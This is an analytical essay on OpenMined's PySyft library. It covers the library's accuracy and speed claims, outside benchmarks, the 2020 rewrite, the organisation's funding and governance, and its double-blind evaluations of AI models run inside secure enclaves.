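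The diabetes result is much worse than it looks. In the Pima dataset, 500 of the 768 people did not have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no diabetes" would be right about 65% of the time. The private models at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 did worse than that, and the ones at ε = 2 and ε = 4 did only one or two percentage points better. Ryffel and colleagues did not make this comparison or give the size of their test set. If they held back a fifth of the data, about 154 people, chance could easily shift the accuracy by four points. So there is no good evidence that any of the private diabetes models learned anything useful.

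Neither set of results includes encrypted training. Ryffel and colleagues stated that the privacy features other than differential privacy do not affect accuracy, but they gave no accuracy or speed figures for encryption.

In OpenMined's later post *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft*, a server trains a classifier on MNIST digits in ordinary PyTorch, then splits the weights into shares. A client splits its images in the same way. Two workers compute the predictions from the shares, so the client doesn't see the model and the server doesn't see the images. The predictions are about 98% accurate. The advertised time was 33 milliseconds per image, with all the workers on one laptop. Encrypted training came later, in a separate OpenMined tutorial that also used MNIST.

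### "The first reliable, general framework"

Ryffel and colleagues introduced PySyft as "the first reliable, general framework for privacy preserving deep learning". "Reliable" is the hardest word to defend, because OpenMined warned users on the download page for an early release after the paper not to protect any data with the code: "at present it is very insecure".

Whether PySyft was first depends on what counts as general. *PrivPy* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2018) had presented a Python system for encrypted machine learning in January, ten months before the PySyft paper. Programmers write code much as they would with NumPy, Python's basic numerical library, and four servers run it on secret shares. PrivPy can run neural networks and has handled a table of 5,000 by 1,000,000 numbers. It also lets users choose between several protocols, including SPDZ. The current text is a revision, so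 some features may be newer than the PySyft paper. TF Encrypted, which brought MPC to the rival framework TensorFlow, appeared at about the same time as the PySyft paper, and Morten Dahl and Jason Mancuso worked on both. OpenMined later wrote in *Introducing PySyft TensorFlow* that it hoped for closer integration with TF Encrypted.

PySyft was therefore not the first general tool for encrypted machine learning in Python. PrivPy's clients send shares of their data to servers, whereas PySyft users could leave the data with its owners and use federated learning, MPC and differential privacy through the same PyTorch commands. PySyft may well have been the first tool to offer this combination in a form suitable for experiments.

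### Outside tests in 2020

*A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification*, by Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach (2020), is the most useful test of PySyft's encryption. Two of the three had also worked on the 2018 paper, which makes their unflattering results more convincing. They trained three networks without encryption, then measured how long various libraries took to classify a single image privately. The libraries included CrypTen, from Facebook's researchers, which uses MPC as PySyft does, and HE-Transformer, which uses homomorphic encryption.

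| Network | Plain PyTorch | PySyft | CrypTen | HE-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple layers | 0.0002 s | 0.5 s | 0.043 s | 15.4 s |
| Digits, with an image-filtering layer | 0.0003 s | 0.66 s | 0.035 s | 12.6 s |
| Malaria cells | 0.0011 s | 8.26 s | 0.25 s | 549 s |

PySyft's accuracy matched plain PyTorch's to two decimal places on all three networks. This supports the 2018 claim for predictions, but not for training.

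PySyft was 12 times slower than CrypTen on the simplest network and 33 times slower on the malaria network, where it was also about 7,500 times slower than plain PyTorch. It sent 39 megabytes between the parties to classify one malaria image, compared with CrypTen's 8. Haralampieva and colleagues attributed the speed gap to how PySyft passed messages and packed and unpacked the data. However, PySyft was much faster than HE-Transformer, a result consistent with Trask's 2017 advice to use MPC for large networks.

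OpenMined's figure of 33 milliseconds per image is hard to reconcile with the half-second in the table. The most likely explanation is that OpenMined classified images in batches of 200, which spreads the fixed overhead across many images, while Haralampieva and colleagues timed them one by one. PySyft was also getting faster. In the version 0.2.9 notes in *Releases*, OpenMined reported a new protocol five times faster than SecureNN, but even a fivefold gain would have left PySyft well behind CrypTen on the malaria network. Version 0.2.8 had already added CrypTen as an option, an integration for which PyTorch announced paid fellowships.

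Reviewers disagreed about PySyft's other features. Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, examined the library as it stood in May 2020. They praised its tutorials but found it complex to use, and reported that it had no built-in way to combine models from different workers. They also wrote that the differential privacy OpenMined advertised was "nowhere to be found". But *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) lists differential privacy among PySyft's features, although it criticises the lack of detailed documentation.

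Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, who were presenting a competing framework, Sherpa.ai, seem to have been too harsh on PySyft. OpenMined's release notes from the 0.2 series mention a function for federated averaging, which combines workers' models, and code for PATE, a method in which several "teacher" models train a "student" through noisy votes. But the notes for versions 0.2.5 to 0.2.9 don't mention the clipped, noisy gradients of the 2018 paper, so the criticism may have been right on that point. PySyft still carried a warning in 2020 not to use it to protect data.

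### The rewrite of November 2020

OpenMined replaced this version with PySyft 0.3.0, which it described as "a complete rewrite" in *PySyft 0.3.0 Release Notes*. Madhava Jay, one of the developers, told OpenMined that the team had released it at PyTorch Developer Day, scheduled for 12 November (PyTorch, 2020). In the release notes, OpenMined promised some continuing support for the 0.2 series, but it ruled out official support in *PySyft*, its introduction to the new code.

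The new library still worked with PyTorch, but it no longer had TorchHook, the command that had let PySyft intercept PyTorch's operations, so old programs broke. In *Federated learning and differential privacy with pytorch*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user trying to run an OpenMined demonstration got an error at the line that called TorchHook. OpenMined marked its old tutorials as deprecated on 18 November 2021. That date does not mark the old library's retirement, because OpenMined's *Duet Demo*, a tutorial for the rewritten library, carries the same notice.

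OpenMined gave no reason for the rewrite in its release notes, but the successor's design suggests some. According to *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021), users could now run commands remotely on any library that OpenMined had mapped, not just on tensors. MPC and homomorphic encryption moved into separate libraries, SyMPC and TenSEAL, so the core no longer had to pass every operation through a chain of special tensors. The release notes for the 0.2 series list several fixes to that tensor system.

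The successor also gave data owners more control. Remote results went into a store on the owner's side, and users had to ask to see them. The owner could answer each request by hand or set a policy to answer automatically. Ryffel and colleagues had not described any check on who could call get(), although later 0.2 releases included a "PrivateTensor" with a list of permitted users.

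## Who has paid for OpenMined and who governs it

Volunteers did most of OpenMined's work in 2017 and 2018, and the earliest grants with published amounts date from 2019. Within five years OpenMined went from offering three people a few months' pay to running a charity that took in $6.1 million in its first year. Almost all the funding whose amount is known has come from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

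### From short fellowships to core funding

The RAAIS Foundation, a British charity that supports AI research and education, paid for the 2019 grants. OpenMined's *RAAIS Grant Announcement* offered three people £2,000 a month each for three months of full-time work, or £18,000 in all. Anyone who couldn't work full-time could take £1,000 a month for six months instead.

Recipients chose from three projects requested by outside organisations. A United Nations privacy team wanted a service that could translate text without having access to its contents. The same team and the University of Oxford wanted a platform for research on data held on many owners' machines. Jon Bloom of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, wanted a tool to let several institutions train a linear model together on encrypted data.

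In December, the PyTorch team at Facebook gave a larger sum, $250,000 for fellowships, again through the RAAIS Foundation. Three fellows would connect Facebook's CrypTen library to PySyft, and six more would make federated learning work on phones and in web browsers. The team also announced cash prizes for speeding up PySyft and for breaking into a server that ran PyGrid, OpenMined's hosting software.

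OpenMined offered each CrypTen fellow £12,000 for three months of full-time work or six months part-time. The full-time rate was double that of the RAAIS grants. The three fellowships together cost about $47,000 at the exchange rate of the time, less than a fifth of PyTorch's gift. The work was due to finish by 1 July 2020, and that November OpenMined replaced the version of PySyft the fellows had been working on.

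The fellowships gave volunteers a way into paid work. OpenMined told applicants it strongly preferred existing contributors, and suggested newcomers first fix a bug suited to beginners. George-Cristian Muraru, one of the nine fellows OpenMined chose, was a master's student in Bucharest who had heard about PySyft from a friend, worked through the tutorials and taken on some easy coding tasks.

In 2021 OpenMined got its first large grant for general running costs. *Open Collective Foundation*, an entry in the Sloan Foundation's grants database, gives the amount as $648,000 for two years of "core operating support". The entry is named after the recipient, which acted as OpenMined's fiscal host, receiving and managing the money on its behalf, because OpenMined had no charity of its own.

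Trask was both the grant's named investigator and the host's treasurer. He held the unpaid treasurer post from 2020 until December 2022, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Opencollective Foundation*. There is no sign that he misused it, but part of a fiscal host's job is to check how its projects spend their money, and that check is weaker when a project's leader is one of the host's officers.

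Other supporters have not published amounts. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta, a Georgetown University research centre and the Christchurch Call for early funding and support. New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, an international campaign against terrorist content online, after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch. OpenMined also announced a partnership with Twitter to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent, and one with Microsoft for the Christchurch Call.

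### Open Philanthropy's money

The first grant Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenMined was $28,320 for research on how privacy technology could serve AI safety. This is probably the "April 2022 support" that Open Philanthropy mentions in describing its next grant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined Software for AI Audits* gives the amount of that next grant as $6 million, for software that would let outside researchers and auditors examine advanced AI systems without compromising privacy, security or trade secrets. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the award to September 2023.

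The third grant was for $10,943,400 over two years. Good Ventures says it was for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Good Ventures does not date the grant, but the money went to the OpenMined Foundation, which dates from 2024.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Who held the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIS Foundation | 2019 | £18,000 | RAAIS Foundation |
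| PyTorch | December 2019 | $250,000 | RAAIS Foundation |
| Sloan Foundation | 2021 | $648,000 | Open Collective Foundation |
| Open Philanthropy | Probably April 2022 | $28,320 | Not published |
| Open Philanthropy | September 2023 | $6,000,000 | Not published |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 or later | $10,943,400 | OpenMined Foundation |

Open Philanthropy's three grants come to almost $17 million, about 95% of the total in the table. The true share must be lower, because the table leaves out companies and governments that have not published what they gave. For the share to be half, they would have to have given about $16 million in total.

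All three grants belong to Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI. The 2019 grants were for areas such as translation and genetics, so the new money changed what OpenMined worked on. It also brought OpenMined back to the subject of Trask's 2017 blog post, although the post was about confining a powerful AI and the aim was now to let outsiders inspect one.

### Testing a model that the tester can't see

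An AI company doesn't want to give its model's weights to outsiders, and an outside tester doesn't want the company to see the test questions, because they could end up in the model's training data. In a double-blind evaluation, the company sends the weights and the tester sends the questions to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its operator can't read it. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results both sides have agreed to, and shuts down.

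OpenMined rehearsed this in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using nothing secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes running GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The final session took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the session agreeing on what to run.

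The first test with real secrets came in 2026. On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini models this way. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither tester saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small one from 2025, so OpenMined's term "frontier-class" overstates how advanced it was.

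The testers could check for themselves whether OpenMined's software was safe. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software that the enclave is running. Anyone can rebuild that software from its public source code and check that the fingerprints match. Either side can hide parts of its own code, as long as the enclave restricts those parts to an approved list of functions that can't send data out.

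Some trust is still necessary. The protection fails if the chip maker helps the cloud provider break it, or if the secret numbers built into the chips leak. In the Gemini tests, the cloud provider was Google, which also had the most obvious reason to want the questions, so the testers were relying on the chip makers not to help it. That is much better than sending Google the questions, but a cloud provider with no stake in the result would have been better.

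### A charity with three directors

The Open Collective Foundation announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve. Mike Strode, its programme officer, told the projects it hosted that they could accept donations until 15 March and had to spend or transfer their remaining money by 30 September. They could move to another host or to a different charity. The Open Collective Foundation (2024) later reported that many had set up their own charities.

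OpenMined's own charity, the OpenMined Foundation, dates from the same year. OpenMined may have set it up because its host was closing, though neither organisation has given that as the reason. A project with millions of dollars in grants had good reason to want its own charity anyway.

The foundation is registered in Delaware. Its first tax return, which the non-profit database Siviq reproduces, covers 2024. Revenue was $6.10 million, all of it donations and grants except for $7,449 in investment income. The public copy does not show the donors' names. Some of the revenue may be older grant money that a previous host passed on, rather than new support.

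Expenses were $2.39 million, of which 86% went to contractors, and the foundation had one employee. It reported 22 people working for it outside the United States, nine of them in Europe, and spent $1.23 million on work abroad. It ended the year with $3.71 million, enough for about a year and a half at the same rate of spending.

The foundation has three voting directors, who appear to be Trask, the president and executive director; Rod Dewar, the secretary; and Ronnie Falcon, the treasurer and chief product officer. The foundation counts two of them as independent but doesn't name them. For tax purposes, a director whom the charity pays as an officer is not independent. Falcon has a paid job there, so if these are the three directors, the independent ones must be Trask and Dewar. Trask qualifies because the foundation doesn't pay him, although he reportedly works for it 40 hours a week.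 Most people would not call a founder and president independent, so the board probably has only one director who is independent in the ordinary sense, Dewar, who reportedly works for the foundation one hour a week.

The foundation has no voting members, and nobody outside the board elects directors or has to approve the board's decisions. It has some ordinary safeguards: an independent audit, minutes of board meetings and a yearly declaration of conflicts of interest. Contributors to the code have no formal say, and Ecosyste.ms lists no governance document in PySyft's repository. Trask wanted ownership of the 2017 marketplace to be spread out, but the foundation has no structure that spreads control over OpenMined itself.

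### Is OpenMined still a volunteer project?

OpenMined's membership has grown since October 2017, when its Slack group had 1,259 members. An undated biography of Trask from the Centre for the Governance of AI puts the community at over 5,000, the Sloan Foundation counted nearly 12,000 members in 2021, and OpenMined claimed more than 17,000 by 2025. These figures may not all measure the same thing, and joining a chat group takes little effort. OpenMined reported 28 volunteers for 2024, which may leave out people who fixed a bug without telling it, but is a better guide to how many people regularly work unpaid.

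The code is less dependent on one person than the board is. By 2025, 539 people had made 23,297 changes to PySyft, according to Ecosyste.ms. The busiest contributor made about 11% of them, which gives the project a "development distribution score" of 0.89 (1 minus that person's share). But the score would be about the same if ten paid engineers had written nearly everything in roughly equal amounts. It also covers the project's whole history, including the volunteer years, so it can't be used to tell who writes PySyft now.

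According to its accounts, the foundation spent $2.04 million on contractors in 2024. Its auditors valued donated services, which can also include free use of facilities, at $470,194. Even if all of that was volunteers' time, it was worth less than a quarter of what the foundation spent on contractors. OpenMined is now a small professional organisation with a large community around it, and volunteers are no longer its main workforce.

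There is a good case for this change. Much of what OpenMined now does is work that few people would volunteer to do, such as getting data past a company's firewall without opening new holes in it, or keeping two organisations' software compatible when they update it at different times. Someone also has to spend months answering questions from Google's lawyers and security engineers. The early PySyft attracted many contributors but was still unsafe to use with private data in 2020. Paid staff were not the only reason for the later progress, because the 2024 and 2026 tests also relied on Nvidia's H100, the first graphics chip with a secure enclave.

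Large donors are hard to replace as well. Everyone benefits if outsiders can test AI models properly, but no single user has much reason to pay for the free software that makes this possible. AI companies could afford to pay, but they would then be funding the tools used to test their own models. A philanthropic donor with no model to protect is a better source of money.

Dependence on that donor is still a serious weakness. The latest Open Philanthropy grant averages about $5.5 million a year, more than twice what OpenMined spent in 2024. If OpenMined expands to match and the grant isn't renewed, its reserves won't last long. A donor this large also influences the choice of projects without giving orders, because staff will propose what they expect it to fund. Hospitals that want better tools for medical research and OpenMined's 17,000 members have no comparable influence.

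Google's position raises a different concern, because the company was an early supporter of OpenMined, owned both the model and the cloud in the 2026 tests, and employs Trask. *Double Blind Evals* lists him under both Google and OpenMined, and the Centre for the Governance of AI describes him as a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His other post, as a doctoral researcher at Oxford, matters less, although Oxford helped commission one of the 2019 projects.

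These ties can help OpenMined, since someone who works at Google is well placed to persuade the company to try something new. They also do little to weaken the security of the tests, because outsiders can check the software. But they could affect decisions that can't be verified this way, such as which companies OpenMined approaches next, or how strongly it complains if one refuses to be tested. The board has only three members, so few people are in a position to object.

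PySyft's licence gives contributors some protection because it lets anyone copy and change the code. Contributors unhappy with the foundation could leave and continue developing the software, but they could not take the grants, or the company agreements that make the software useful for testing AI.
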